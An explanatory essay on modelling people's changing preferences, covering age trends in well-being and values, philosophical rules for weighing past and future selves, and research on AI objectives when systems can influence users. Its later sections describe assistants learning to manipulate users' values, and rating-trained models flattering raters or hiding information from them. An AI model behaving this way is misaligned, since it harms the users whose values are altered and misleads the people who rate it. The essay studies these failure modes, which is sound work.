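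Later experiments suggest the effect is often smaller. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure in 2012 and found only a very weak effect on the prices of ordinary goods, and none on the value people placed on lotteries. A 2021 meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides found a moderate effect on average. So the original figures are probably a poor guide to how much a random number usually matters. Prices for a keyboard are also weak evidence of how much people care about their children. But the experiment gives a builder good reason to trust the order of people's answers more than the exact amounts, especially when the options are unfamiliar.

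### When preferences are fixed but unknown

Models of uncertain preferences usually assume that a person's true preferences are fixed and estimate them from evidence. This works well when Marta finds out that she loves the sea. Suppose a builder initially gives this a 50% chance, and knows that people who love the sea choose it for 80% of their holidays, while other people choose it for 40%. Each seaside holiday doubles the odds. After one, the chance that she loves the sea is 67%, and after three it is 89%. Marta could have made the same calculation herself before moving inland.

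The same method can handle a missing fact if the model represents beliefs separately from preferences. A builder who knows that Marta overestimated the risk of the tablet can predict what she would choose if she knew the true figure. The builder needs some evidence of her beliefs besides her choices, because the same refusal could come from overestimating the risk or from dreading the reaction.

Estimating a fixed preference fails when Marta is deciding whether to have a child. A builder might report a 60% chance that she "really" wants one, but if what she wants depends on whether she has the child, there may be no single preference for that figure to describe. The builder can instead estimate how likely parenthood is to change her, and in what direction. This prediction may be useful, but she still faces the choice in the table above.

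It also fails when the question creates the preference. Averaging many answers removes random errors, because some are too high and others too low. But if Marta would offer anything from $16 to $56 for the keyboard depending on the number she had just seen, the average, and so her "true" price, would depend on which numbers the builder showed her. The model could still report the whole range. It could advise her to buy the keyboard at $10 and not at $90, but at $30 her answers would give it no basis for advice either way.

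## Measuring how well-being and values change with age

Nobody can predict how parenthood will change Marta, but a builder might learn how people usually change between 28 and 80. If these changes are regular enough, the builder can add age to the model as a variable. *The development of subjective well-being across the life span* (Buecker, Luhmann and colleagues, 2023) combined data from 443 samples totalling 460,902 people. All the studies were longitudinal, meaning that researchers questioned the same people at least twice.

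The team distinguished life satisfaction from two measures of emotion, positive feeling (such as joy and interest) and negative feeling (such as fear, anger and sadness).

### Three measures with different curves

The team estimated how much the average changed per year in each of twelve age bands, measured in standard deviations, and then added up the yearly changes. For example, negative feeling fell by 0.044 standard deviations a year among people in their thirties, or 0.44 over the decade.

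| | Ages | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| **Life satisfaction** | 9 to 16 | −0.56 |
| | 16 to 70 | +0.16 |
| | 70 to 96 | −0.24 |
| **Positive feeling** | 9 to 70 | −1.64 |
| | 70 to 80 | +0.20 |
| | 80 to 94 | −0.27 |
| **Negative feeling** | 9 to 12 | −0.12 |
| | 12 to 22 | +0.20 |
| | 22 to 60 | −0.92 |
| | 60 to 87 | +0.58 |

In several places the yearly figures add up to somewhat more than these published totals. The largest gaps are in the first fall in life satisfaction, where the yearly figures add up to 0.70, and the long fall in negative feeling, where they add up to 1.09. The curves have the same shape either way.

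Whether life gets better between 30 and 60 depends on the measure. Based on the yearly figures, life satisfaction rises by only 0.11 over this period. Positive feeling, such as joy and interest, falls by 0.63, which on its own would suggest that life gets worse. But negative feeling, such as fear and sadness, falls by 0.75, which on its own would suggest that it gets better. A hedonist has to combine the two, and the result depends on their relative weight. If they count equally, people gain 0.12, but if positive feeling counts one and a half times as much, they lose about 0.20. Both results assume that a standard deviation of joy is comparable to a standard deviation of sadness, which nobody has shown.

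Buecker and colleagues point to earlier evidence that emotions of every sort become less intense with age, which might explain the fall in both kinds of feeling. They also suggest that young adults face many competing demands, which might reduce joy, and have a strong sense of control over their lives, which might reduce distress.

The curves are much less certain than their smooth shapes suggest. Of the 36 estimates of yearly change, only three have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero: life satisfaction from 9 to 12 and from 12 to 14, and negative feeling in the thirties. Buecker and colleagues accept that adult life satisfaction might be flat rather than slowly rising. The fall in positive feeling looks more secure than its individual estimates do, because 11 of the 12 show a decline. Life satisfaction in the thirties rises by an average of 0.007 a year, but the true yearly change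 seems to vary between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The team tested whether sex, country, ethnicity, type of sample or choice of questionnaire explained differences between studies, and none did. Most of the samples came from Europe and North America.

### The U-shaped curve and its recent change

Economists have long reported a different pattern, in which happiness falls until about age 50 and then rises. Blanchflower (2025), in *The Global Decline in the Mental Health of the Young*, counts well over 600 papers that report this U-shape, with data from 145 countries. However, Buecker and colleagues found no U-shape in any of their three measures. Life satisfaction dipped by only 0.03 between ages 40 and 50, and negative feeling was lowest at 60.

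Part of the disagreement comes from method. Many of the studies that found a U-shaped curve compared people of different ages at a single date, so the 50-year-olds and the 20-year-olds also belonged to different generations. But researchers have found U-shaped, S-shaped, rising and falling curves even in the same German longitudinal data by analysing it differently. Statistical controls can make a large difference. Holding health constant means comparing an 80-year-old with an equally ill 50-year-old, which leaves out one of the main effects of ageing. Someone who knows only Marta's age needs the estimate without that control, but a builder whose model already includes her health needs the estimate with it, because otherwise her failing health would lower her score twice.

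The pattern seems to have changed recently. *The declining mental health of the young* (Blanchflower, Bryson and Xu, 2025) uses American health surveys in which people reported on how many of the past 30 days their mental health was not good, and defines despair as an answer of 30. Despair was most common in middle age between 2009 and 2018, but from 2019 it was most common among the youngest adults and fell steadily with age. Between 2009 and 2023–24, the rate rose from 5.6% to 9.3% among women under 25 and from 3.0% to 6.6% among men of that age, while the rate among people over 45 hardly changed. British data show a similar reversal. In an online survey of 44 countries between 2020 and 2025, 13.7% of people aged 18 to 24 were in severe distress, compared with 0.9% of those aged 65 to 74.

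The evidence is weaker for milder unhappiness. In another British survey that Blanchflower and colleagues used, anxiety between 2018 and 2021 still peaked at ages 50 to 54 after they adjusted for work, education and other characteristics, though the gap between that group and teenagers had narrowed from 0.83 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 10.

Despair and anxiety also differ from low life satisfaction, though satisfaction seems to have moved in the same direction. *The Global Flourishing Study*, which covers 22 countries, found that life satisfaction plotted against age now looks more like a J than a U, with the young no longer much more satisfied than the middle-aged. In another analysis of 22 countries, *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures*, people over 80 scored half a point higher than those aged 18 to 24. That paper warns that contented old people may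 be more willing to answer surveys, which would make old age look better than it is.

Buecker and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because most of their studies began before the change. On average, the first measurement dates from about 2007. For a builder, this means an age curve can go out of date even if it was once accurate.

### Age, date and birth year

A rise in unhappiness among young people could have three kinds of explanation. Something about being young may have got worse (an age effect), conditions in general may have worsened in a way that happens to show among the young (a period effect), or this generation may differ from earlier ones and stay different as it ages (a cohort effect). *Generational differences in mental health and drivers of youth mental health decline* calls separating these effects a central challenge and reports that findings conflict.

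More data cannot fully solve the problem, because anyone's age is the date minus their year of birth:

age − date + birth year = 0

Suppose well-being changes at a steady rate with each of the three, and that a 40-year-old in 2000 scores 7:

score = 7 + a × (age − 40) + p × (date − 2000) + b × (birth year − 1960)

Adding any number c to both the age slope a and the birth-year slope b, and subtracting c from the date slope p, changes the score by c × (age − date + birth year). This is c times zero, so every prediction stays the same. The next table gives three sets of invented slopes, in points per year.

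| | Age | Date | Birth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ageing helps** | +0.03 | −0.02 | 0 |
| **Ageing does nothing** | 0 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| **Ageing harms** | −0.02 | +0.03 | −0.05 |

All three sets of slopes give exactly the same scores:

| | In 2000 | In 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| **Aged 40** | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| **Aged 60** | 7.6 | 7.2 |

Even a survey of ten million people would fit all three equally well. Following the same people over time doesn't distinguish between them either, although researchers often recommend it for this purpose. Someone born in 1960 goes from 7.0 to 7.2 in twenty years, a rise of 0.01 a year, which is the age slope plus the date slope in every row. Comparing 40- and 60-year-olds in 2000 gives 0.03 a year, which is the age slope minus the birth-year slope. Longitudinal studies remove differences between generations, but they can't separate the effects of ageing from those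 of whatever else was happening in the world.

Data can show where the curve of well-being against age bends, because adding a straight line to a curve never creates or removes a bend. If the trend in well-being changes at age 50, a large enough survey can detect the change. But adding a steep enough line to a U-shaped curve makes it only rise or only fall, so the data alone can't show that people are unhappiest in middle age.

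To get a single answer, researchers have to add an assumption. Some assume that generations don't differ, which selects the first row of slopes. Others assume that good and bad years cancel out and leave no long-term trend, or that people born within a few years of each other share the same generational effect. Still others replace the date with a measure such as the unemployment rate and assume that nothing else about the times matters. Buecker and colleagues tested whether yearly change differed between generations and found no sign that it did. This supports combining their studies into one curve, but it doesn't show that generations are equally happy, because one generation could be less happy than another at every age and still follow a curve of the same shape.

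The choice of assumption changes the predictions if a trend stops. Take someone who was 40 in 2020 and scored 6.6. If all the trends continue, every row gives 6.8 for her at 60. If the effect of the date stops in 2020, the first row gives 7.2 and the third gives 6.2. The same uncertainty applies to the unhappiness of today's young adults. If it is specific to their generation, the peak of despair will shift to older ages as they age, and by 2045 surveys may again find a crisis in middle age. If it comes from what being young is now like, they will recover as they get older, and the next group of young people will be unhappy instead.

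### When a rating stays the same

Suppose Marta rates her health at 7 out of 10 when she is 70, and again at 80, when she has arthritis. She may have learned to do things differently, so that her health affects her daily life less than she had feared and she feels as well as before. Psychologists call this *adaptation*. Or she may now mean "good for someone of 80", so that the second 7 describes worse health than the first. This is a *response shift*, a change in how a person understands or uses a rating scale. With adaptation, her well-being may be the same despite the changes in her life, but with a response shift it may have fallen without the model showing it.

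Researchers detect adaptation by questioning people before an event and repeatedly after it. If a woman's life satisfaction drops from 8 to 5 when she loses her job and is back at 8 three years later, although she is still unemployed, she has apparently adapted. Early researchers thought people adapted to nearly everything. According to their *set-point theory*, marriage, divorce or unemployment changes people's well-being only temporarily, before they return to a largely individual baseline. Twin and family studies give the theory some support by attributing 36% to 40% of the differences in well-being to genes. But later studies found that many people never return to their baseline. Thieme and Dittrich (2015), in *A life-span perspective on life satisfaction*, list unemployment, widowhood and disability among the events whose effects can last, and cite an estimate that less than 30% of people's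 original rank order in life satisfaction remains in the long run. Buecker and colleagues add that major events usually affect life satisfaction for longer than they affect feelings, so a person's mood may recover well before her satisfaction with her life does.

Ratings alone can't distinguish adaptation from a response shift, since either may leave a rating of 7 unchanged. In one method, the *then-test*, Marta at 80 rates her health at 70 again by her present standards. If she now gives it a 9, her health has fallen by 2 points on her current scale, and the scale itself has moved by 2 points. However, she may misremember how well she was. In another method, she rates the same fictional person at both ages, someone who can walk half a mile but not climb stairs. If her rating of that person rises from 5 to 7, she has become more lenient. This method doesn't rely on her memory of her health,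 but it assumes that she judges herself as she judges others. Statisticians can also compare answers to related questions to see whether, for instance, pain now affects people's overall ratings less than it used to.

Health researchers use "response shift" more widely, to include changes in which parts of life matter to a person and in what she thinks a good life is. A builder should correct Marta's answers if she now uses the rating scale differently. But if she now cares less about walking and more about her grandchildren, a correction would remove the change that the model is supposed to follow.

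A whole population can also change how it uses a scale. *The generational happiness switch in Norway* reports the suspicion that young people's falling scores partly reflect a culture that encourages them to examine themselves and think in therapeutic terms. If so, a student today might say she has poor mental health when her mother would have said she was having a bad week. This probably explains some of the change but is unlikely to explain all of it. Blanchflower and colleagues cite figures showing that suicide among Americans aged 12 to 17 rose from 3.7 to 6.3 per 100,000 between 2008 and 2020, and a change in how people answer questionnaires can't explain that rise.

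### How values change

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the most widely used list of values. It has ten, which he arranges in a circle so that neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. They form four groups:

| Group | Basic values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| **Conservation** | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| **Openness to change** | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |
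| **Self-transcendence** | Universalism, benevolence | Self-enhancement |
| **Self-enhancement** | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence |

Surveys taken at a single date find that older people value conservation and self-transcendence more, and openness and self-enhancement less. Political scientists have often attributed this to differences between generations, on the theory that values form in youth and then stay fixed. Testing that theory requires following adults for a long time, which few studies have done.

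Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed 242 German peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years, from an average age of 28 to 46. On a scale from 0 to 8, the average importance of conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16, and that of self-transcendence from 6.19 to 6.41. Self-enhancement fell by about 0.2. Openness fell from 4.76 to 4.58 during their thirties, perhaps because careers and small children left little time for adventure, and then returned to 4.76.

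These are changes in the *average*, which may not show how individuals change. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara rate tradition at 3, 5 and 7. If they later rate it at 4, 6 and 8, the average has risen by 1 and their order is the same. If they instead later rate it at 7, 5 and 3, the average is the same, but Ana and Cara have swapped places. Researchers measure changes in order by the correlation between people's scores at two dates, which is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

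Among the activists, scores measured three and a half years apart had a correlation of 0.48 to 0.69, depending on the group of values and the period. People's rankings relative to one another were broadly stable but still shifted considerably. About 45% of the variation in scores came from changes in individuals' answers between dates, but steady trends over time explained only about 3% to 5.5% of the variation. Some of the rest is presumably error in answers to a ten-question survey. Even so, people who stay in the same study for 18 years clearly don't all change their values in the same way.

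The activists are an unusual group, so Smallenbroek and colleagues also analysed a representative German survey of 19,566 people. Conservation and self-transcendence rose there too and self-enhancement fell, but openness declined overall, and the curves for conservation and self-enhancement differed between people with and without higher education. The two sets of results are only loosely comparable because conservation was measured differently. The activists rated social order, politeness and respect for tradition, while the national survey used the importance of having children and a happy partnership, which someone could easily value without caring about tradition.

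Broad groups of values can also hide differences. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* compared people aged 18 to 75 and found that hedonism declined steadily with age, while self-direction and stimulation stayed roughly level, although all three belong to openness. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Smallenbroek and colleagues followed adults in the Netherlands for 12 years. They reported that the youngest generation came to care more about self-direction and less about stimulation, so a single score for openness would have missed both changes.

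Even these curves depend on when researchers collect the data. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe an analysis of German data from the early 1990s in which the importance of family peaked at about age 30 and had declined by 60. In data from 2004 and 2008, it peaked at the same age but then stayed fairly stable. A builder who used the first curve to predict the values of 60-year-old Germans in those later years would have underestimated how important family was to them.

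### A shorter future

The psychologist Laura Carstensen's *socioemotional selectivity theory* is one explanation for why priorities should change with age. People with a long future ahead have reason to invest in it by acquiring skills and meeting strangers who may prove useful. As they realise that their time is limited, they turn to what is emotionally rewarding now, such as an evening with an old friend. According to the theory, older people also get better at choosing situations that make them feel good.

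Buecker and colleagues tested the theory's prediction that feelings improve in later life, and their results mostly go against it. Negative feeling rises after 60, and positive feeling is lower at 94 than at 70 despite an increase in between. A defender can reply that the theory is mainly about what people pursue, and that failing health or the death of friends may outweigh the benefits of even very good choices. This is reasonable, but it also means that measurements of feeling can't confirm the theory. Evidence about priorities is a better test, but it is mixed. The steady decline in the importance of power and achievement fits the theory. The choice survey by Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues fits it less well, because calm and time with loved ones had about the same weight at all ages.

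If the theory is right, a model should use the time a person expects to have left instead of her age. A woman of 30 with a terminal illness would have priorities closer to those of a healthy woman of 85, so advice from a model based on age would suit her badly. Expected time is easy to add to a model but harder to find out, since few surveys include the question.

### Predicting one's own change

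*The End of History Illusion* (2013), by Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, argues that people expect to change much less than they will, which would make their predictions a poor guide for a builder. Some of the more than 19,000 participants, aged 18 to 68, described how their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how they would change in the next ten. The researchers compared the predictions of 28-year-olds, for example, with the memories of 38-year-olds. At every age, people remembered more change than those ten years younger predicted. In a smaller experiment, people would pay $129 on average for a concert in ten years' time by their current favourite band, but only $80 for a concert now by their favourite band of ten years ago.

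The comparison relies on people's memories, which may exaggerate how much they changed. A separate longitudinal study supported the researchers' findings on personality, but they had no such check for values. *Bottom‐up or top‐down?* (Busseri and Mise, 2020) describes research in which young adults remember their past life satisfaction as worse than it was and predict more improvement than usually comes, while older adults predict too large a decline. People therefore seem to expect too much change in life satisfaction, which is the opposite of the illusion.

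Another objection is statistical. People who have no idea which way their values will move would appear to have the illusion even if their expectations were perfectly accurate. Suppose Marta rates the importance of tradition at 5 and thinks that in ten years she is equally likely to rate it 3 or 7. She is certain that her rating will change by 2 points, but if a survey asks for her best guess, the sensible answer is 5, and a researcher would record that she expects no change. Asking for a range would reveal the change she expects, so a builder who wants people's own forecasts should ask for one.

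### What age can contribute to a model

A few patterns are regular enough to use. Life satisfaction falls between about ages 9 and 14. Negative feeling falls during the thirties and probably for some time afterwards, and well-being seems to worsen in late old age by all three measures. Adults in the few long studies came to care more about conservation and less about self-enhancement. The dip in middle age is too small and too disputed to include. Any curve for people under 25 needs a date, because it has changed so much in the last decade.

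These patterns are of little use for predicting any one person's satisfaction. If scores follow a bell curve and vary equally at all ages, a rise of 0.16 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen 70-year-old has about a 55% chance of being more satisfied than a randomly chosen 16-year-old. The fall in childhood is larger, so a 9-year-old has about a 65% chance of being more satisfied than a 16-year-old. In German panel data, Thieme and Dittrich found that satisfaction with life, work, family and health differs more between people at older ages, so the average describes an 80-year-old less well than a 40-year-old.

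For values, the activists' figures allow a direct comparison. Conservation scores had a standard deviation of 1.29, and a typical correlation over three and a half years was 0.63. If the spread stays the same, a forecast from someone's last score will typically miss by about 1 point:

1.29 × √(1 − 0.63²) = 1.00

The average rise over the whole 18 years was 0.49 points. A builder who adjusted Marta's last answer for the usual effect of ageing would add about a tenth of a point for those three and a half years, but her actual score could easily have risen or fallen by ten times that much.

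## Deciding which values count when a person's values change

When Marta was deciding whether to have a child, even a perfect forecast would not have settled whether her earlier or her later values should count. Parfit (1984) illustrates the problem in *Reasons and Persons* with a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to let him revoke the document.

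Someone who has received a promise can normally release the person who made it, unless something clouds their judgement. If a smoker has made a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, he can't cancel the promise by begging for one. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. Parfit argues that the Russian's wife can consider herself bound only if she believes she made her promise to someone else, the young man she married, who is no longer there to release her. Her position would then resemble that of someone who had promised a friend, now dead, to help his children.

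This way of thinking seems natural to Parfit because he believes what matters in survival is psychological connection, which comes in degrees and usually weakens over time. There is no fixed point at which one self ends and another begins, so measuring how much the Russian has changed would not show whether his wife is still bound. People could also abuse the idea, but someone who robbed a bank this morning can't escape blame by saying that only his past self did it.

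### Counting only present values

The simplest rule is to use the values a person has when they choose. It works well when the person no longer holds their old values. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band but has lost all interest in it and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends ask her to join their new band and a university offers her a place to study physics. It would be odd to advise her to join the band because she used to want to.

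The rule works less well when the effects of a choice come much later. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Erik, can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month and receive a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably wouldn't at ninety. A defender of present values can reply that Erik now wants his older self to enjoy himself, so he already has a reason to refuse. This reply helps with Erik's case but not with the Russian's, because the Russian now wants to overrule his older self.

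An adviser who followed the Russian's present values would also help him give the land away when he was young and get it back in middle age. More seriously, the rule gives whoever is choosing complete power over later selves, who have to live with the result and, like future generations, have no vote and cannot defend themselves. Parfit discusses a boy who starts to smoke, knowing and hardly caring that he may suffer greatly for it fifty years later. Parfit thinks it can be rational for the boy to care less about someone to whom he is so weakly connected, but still wrong to impose the risk on him.

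### Scoring each period by the values held in it

In *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, Krister Bykvist defends a constraint he calls "diagonalism", on which only the values a person holds during a period count towards how well that period goes for them. In a table with a row for the values held at each date and a column for each period of life, only the cells on the diagonal count. Losing the estates would be good for the Russian while he was still a socialist and bad for him afterwards, and his youthful ideals would not affect how well his middle age was going.

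The same idea applies to a choice between two possible lives. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. He concludes that when she evaluates a life, it doesn't matter how she would feel about it if she didn't lead it. The scores here are invented.

| | Married life | Single life |
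|---|---|---|
| **Judged by the values she would have if married** | 4 | 6 |
| **Judged by the values she would have if single** | 7 | 5 |

Whichever life she leads, her values will then favour the other, so asking which life she would prefer gives no stable answer. If only the 4 and the 5 count, she should stay single, although she will then wish she had married.

Bykvist argues in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that using all four numbers risks incoherence if preferences determine which life is *better* for a person while desires determine which is *good* for them. Suppose the woman would be fairly content in her marriage, though she would rather be single, and would hate being single if she were. The single life is better for her according to the preferences she would have when married, but the desires she would have in each life make the marriage good for her and the single life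 bad. This is incoherent because a bad life can't be better than a good one.

The main problem with this approach, as with Lin's rule, is that it favours any change that makes a person easier to satisfy. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post, imagines a pill that would make a happy person abandon their career, goals and loved ones but increase their lifetime well-being. If the values held at each time are all that matter, they should take it. The post argues that taking it could be worse for someone who wants to honour the attachments they already have. The objection is strong, but people often replace their friends and ambitions in ordinary life too, only more slowly, and few think that makes them worse off. Part of what seems wrong with the pill may be how it causes the change.

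### Weighing all the selves together

Richard Pettigrew spent many years deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, says that in such a situation he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. The collective's score for an option is a weighted average of the scores that its members give it:

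U(o) = α₁U₁(o) + α₂U₂(o) + … + αₙUₙ(o)

Each U(o) on the right is the value that one past, present or future self gives to option o. Each α is that self's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Since a choice can affect which future selves will exist, the selves who score an option are those who would exist if the person took it.

In Pettigrew's main example, Aneri has offers from the police and from a council that needs a conservation officer. Police work would frustrate her as she is, because it leaves little room for self-direction. But people often take on the values that suit their jobs, and if she joined the police she would probably come to value conformity more. Police work would then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. Suppose conservation scores 7, and her values stay the same if she chooses it. Police work scores 2.5 by her present values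 and 7.5 by the values she would acquire. If her present self has weight α and her future self has the rest, police work scores

2.5α + 7.5(1 − α) = 7.5 − 5α

Pettigrew's rule scores the police above 7 only if α, the weight given to her present self, is below 0.1. Otherwise, her present dislike of the job keeps the score at 7 or lower. A rule that counts only the values held at the time would favour the police once she had changed, because 7.5 is more than 7.

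The formula can also balance the two Russians. Suppose the young man scores giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, and the older man scores giving it away at 2 and keeping it at 8. With equal weights, giving it away scores 6 and keeping it scores 4. Giving it away scores higher whenever the young man has more than 0.375 of the total weight.

The weights are hard to choose. One suggestion draws on Parfit's view that it's reasonable to care less about a self to whom one is less psychologically connected. On that basis, the Russian at 25 might give his young self a weight of 0.7, so that giving the land away scores 7.6 and keeping it scores 2.4. At 50 he might give his young self only 0.2, and keeping it would score 6.4 against 3.6 for giving it away. A lawyer could then charge him once for signing the document and again for revoking it. Pettigrew argues that being exploitable in this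 way doesn't make a person irrational. That seems right, because nobody would call two people irrational for paying to undo each other's decisions. But his wife still has to know which weights to use. If the self who is choosing sets them, the decision again depends mostly on his present values, and if someone else sets them, that person needs a reason for choosing those weights over others.

The average also requires a common scale. A simple method is to assign 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to its best. If the only outcomes were keeping the land and giving it away, the young man's passion for reform would then count exactly as much as the older man's reluctance to give up the land, even if that reluctance were mild. Observing what each self would sacrifice for his aims might improve the scale, but it would not determine how much a self who no longer exists should count.

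### When a system can change the values that judge it

The problem becomes harder when whoever is helping a person can also change what that person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. So far, this is the Russian's problem on a smaller scale. But if the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her health worries satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well, the assistant would learn to soothe her. She would end up eating badly and be truly satisfied, although the Alice who gave the first instruction would be horrified.

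Researchers usually describe a system that learns by trial and error with a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the system, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how they judge events, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Every θ has its own reward function, Rθ, so different versions of a person can score the same event differently. The rule for what happens next becomes

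T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world moves from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ when the system takes action a. The system's actions can therefore change the reward function as well as the world. Making θ part of the state describes the problem but doesn't solve it, because someone still has to decide which reward function to use when scoring each step.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first one at −100, but once he has changed, he scores each further one at +100. If the system adds up his reactions as they occur, converting him gives a positive total from the third step onwards. If it goes by his original values, it should leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* when no course of action is best by all the reward functions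 that a person could come to have. They also point out that influence with the same scores can seem desirable in a different story. A teacher who gets a reluctant pupil to love the violin might produce the same scores. The correct verdict may therefore depend on facts that are not included in the scores.

### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give to such a system.

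| Objective | Whose values score the steps | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Real-time reward** | The person's values at each step | Often rewards changing the person |
| **Final reward** | The values they have at the end | Rewards any change they end up approving |
| **Initial reward** | The values they had at the start | Can lock in old values or make the later person miserable |
| **Natural shifts** | The values they would probably have had at each step without the system | Gives up on helping them improve on that course, and can still reward influence |
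| **Constrained real-time** | Their values at each step, provided those values develop as they would have without the system | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| **Myopic reward** | Their present values, looking only one step ahead | Can still reward quick influence, and limits what the system can do |
| **Privileged reward** | One set of values that the designer considers correct | The designer must choose the set, and serving it may still change the person |
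| **ParetoUD** | Every set of values they could have, each of which must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

Some existing systems are already trained on something like the riskier objectives. Training a recommendation system to increase clicks over a long period is close to using real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a language model on people's ratings of its finished answers is more like using final reward. The model can raise its score by flattering the raters or hiding information from them, as long as they approve when they rate the answer.

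Carroll and colleagues show that scoring everything by a person's initial values is not a safe way to stop a system from manipulating them, even though changing their values would not change the scores. A therapy chatbot that kept to a user's initial values might go on encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the user would otherwise have come to question. Scoring by initial values can even reward a system for changing someone. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, although from then on he would score every step at −10. Regular retraining doesn't necessarily help, because someone who has already changed may ask to stay that way.

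Another idea is to limit how far ahead a system plans. This prevents some kinds of slow manipulation, but a system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly to avoid that. But a longer horizon also makes it more worthwhile to influence people for later gains. If changing a person loses 100 points and then gains one point at every step, the system recovers the loss after 100 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of values and a one-way change between them. If the average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that uses real-time reward and has a long enough horizon will always change the person.

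ParetoUD, their own proposal, permits influence only when every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that can't be made better by one version's values without becoming worse by another's. This would allow a tutor to teach a pupil something the pupil would welcome both before and after learning it. But in Bob's case the two versions disagree completely, so the system can't act. The rule also gives a veto to every version of Bob that the system could produce. If the system is persuasive enough to make him hate being helped, that possible Bob could block help the actual Bob wants. Excluding that version would require judging which versions of Bob deserve a say.

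Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their tiny examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The researchers assume that the designer already knows every reward function and how it changes, so better measurement of people's preferences would not remove the difficulty. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without any theory of which self to serve.

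### The same two years scored three ways

A small example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose an assistant plans Marta's evenings for two years. If it leaves her values alone, she spends both years seeing friends. If it influences her, she sees friends in the first year while the assistant gradually interests her in an online game. By the second year, her values have changed and she plays it most nights. The scores are invented.

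| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Without influence, by her original values** | 5 | 5 |
| **With influence, by her original values** | 5 | 2 |
| **With influence, by her new values** | 3 | 9 |

Without influence she keeps her original values, so every rule gives a total of 10. With influence, the total depends on which row the builder uses for each year.

| Scoring rule | Without influence | With influence |
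|---|---|---|
| **Values held at the time** | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| **Original values** | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| **Final values** | 5 + 5 = 10 | 3 + 9 = 12 |

Changing Marta looks like a large gain by the values she holds at the time, a smaller gain by her final values and a loss by her original ones. Pettigrew's average gives 7 for her original self and 12 for her later self, so it favours influence only if her original self gets less than 0.4 of the weight. These totals assume that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its periods, which Velleman denies. ParetoUD would forbid the influence, because her original values rate it below inaction. The myopic rule would rank the two courses equally in the first year, when both score 5.

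Suppose the assistant interests Marta in an amateur orchestra instead, and every score stays the same. Many people who object to the game would be pleased about the orchestra. Some of them may think music is better than gaming, in which case they are relying on an objective list. Others may be imagining that Marta made an informed choice to join the orchestra, while the assistant lured her into the game.

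### Judging the change by how it happens

Some writers have proposed judging nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options, by asking people afterwards whether they approve. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein worry that this test often fails for transformative experiences. As Pettigrew explains, a person may approve of the nudge only because it changed their values.

Later approval can mislead even when nobody is manipulating anyone. In another of Pettigrew's cases, Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she didn't wait, she would love the child she had and would not wish she had had a different one, but that doesn't make it sensible to conceive now. Regret is no better as a test. Cheragh is thinking of writing a novel, and she will regret either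 choice. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise until her own book disappoints her, and if she doesn't, she will wish she had.

Ammann proposes judging a change of values by how it came about. For example, suppose Daniel is bored by jazz but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Both end up with the same value, but most people would accept Daniel's change and object to Elsa's. On this account, a change is *legitimate* to the extent that the person directs it and can slow it, stop it or alter its course. Finley's case is somewhere in between, because he becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation system keeps suggesting videos about it.

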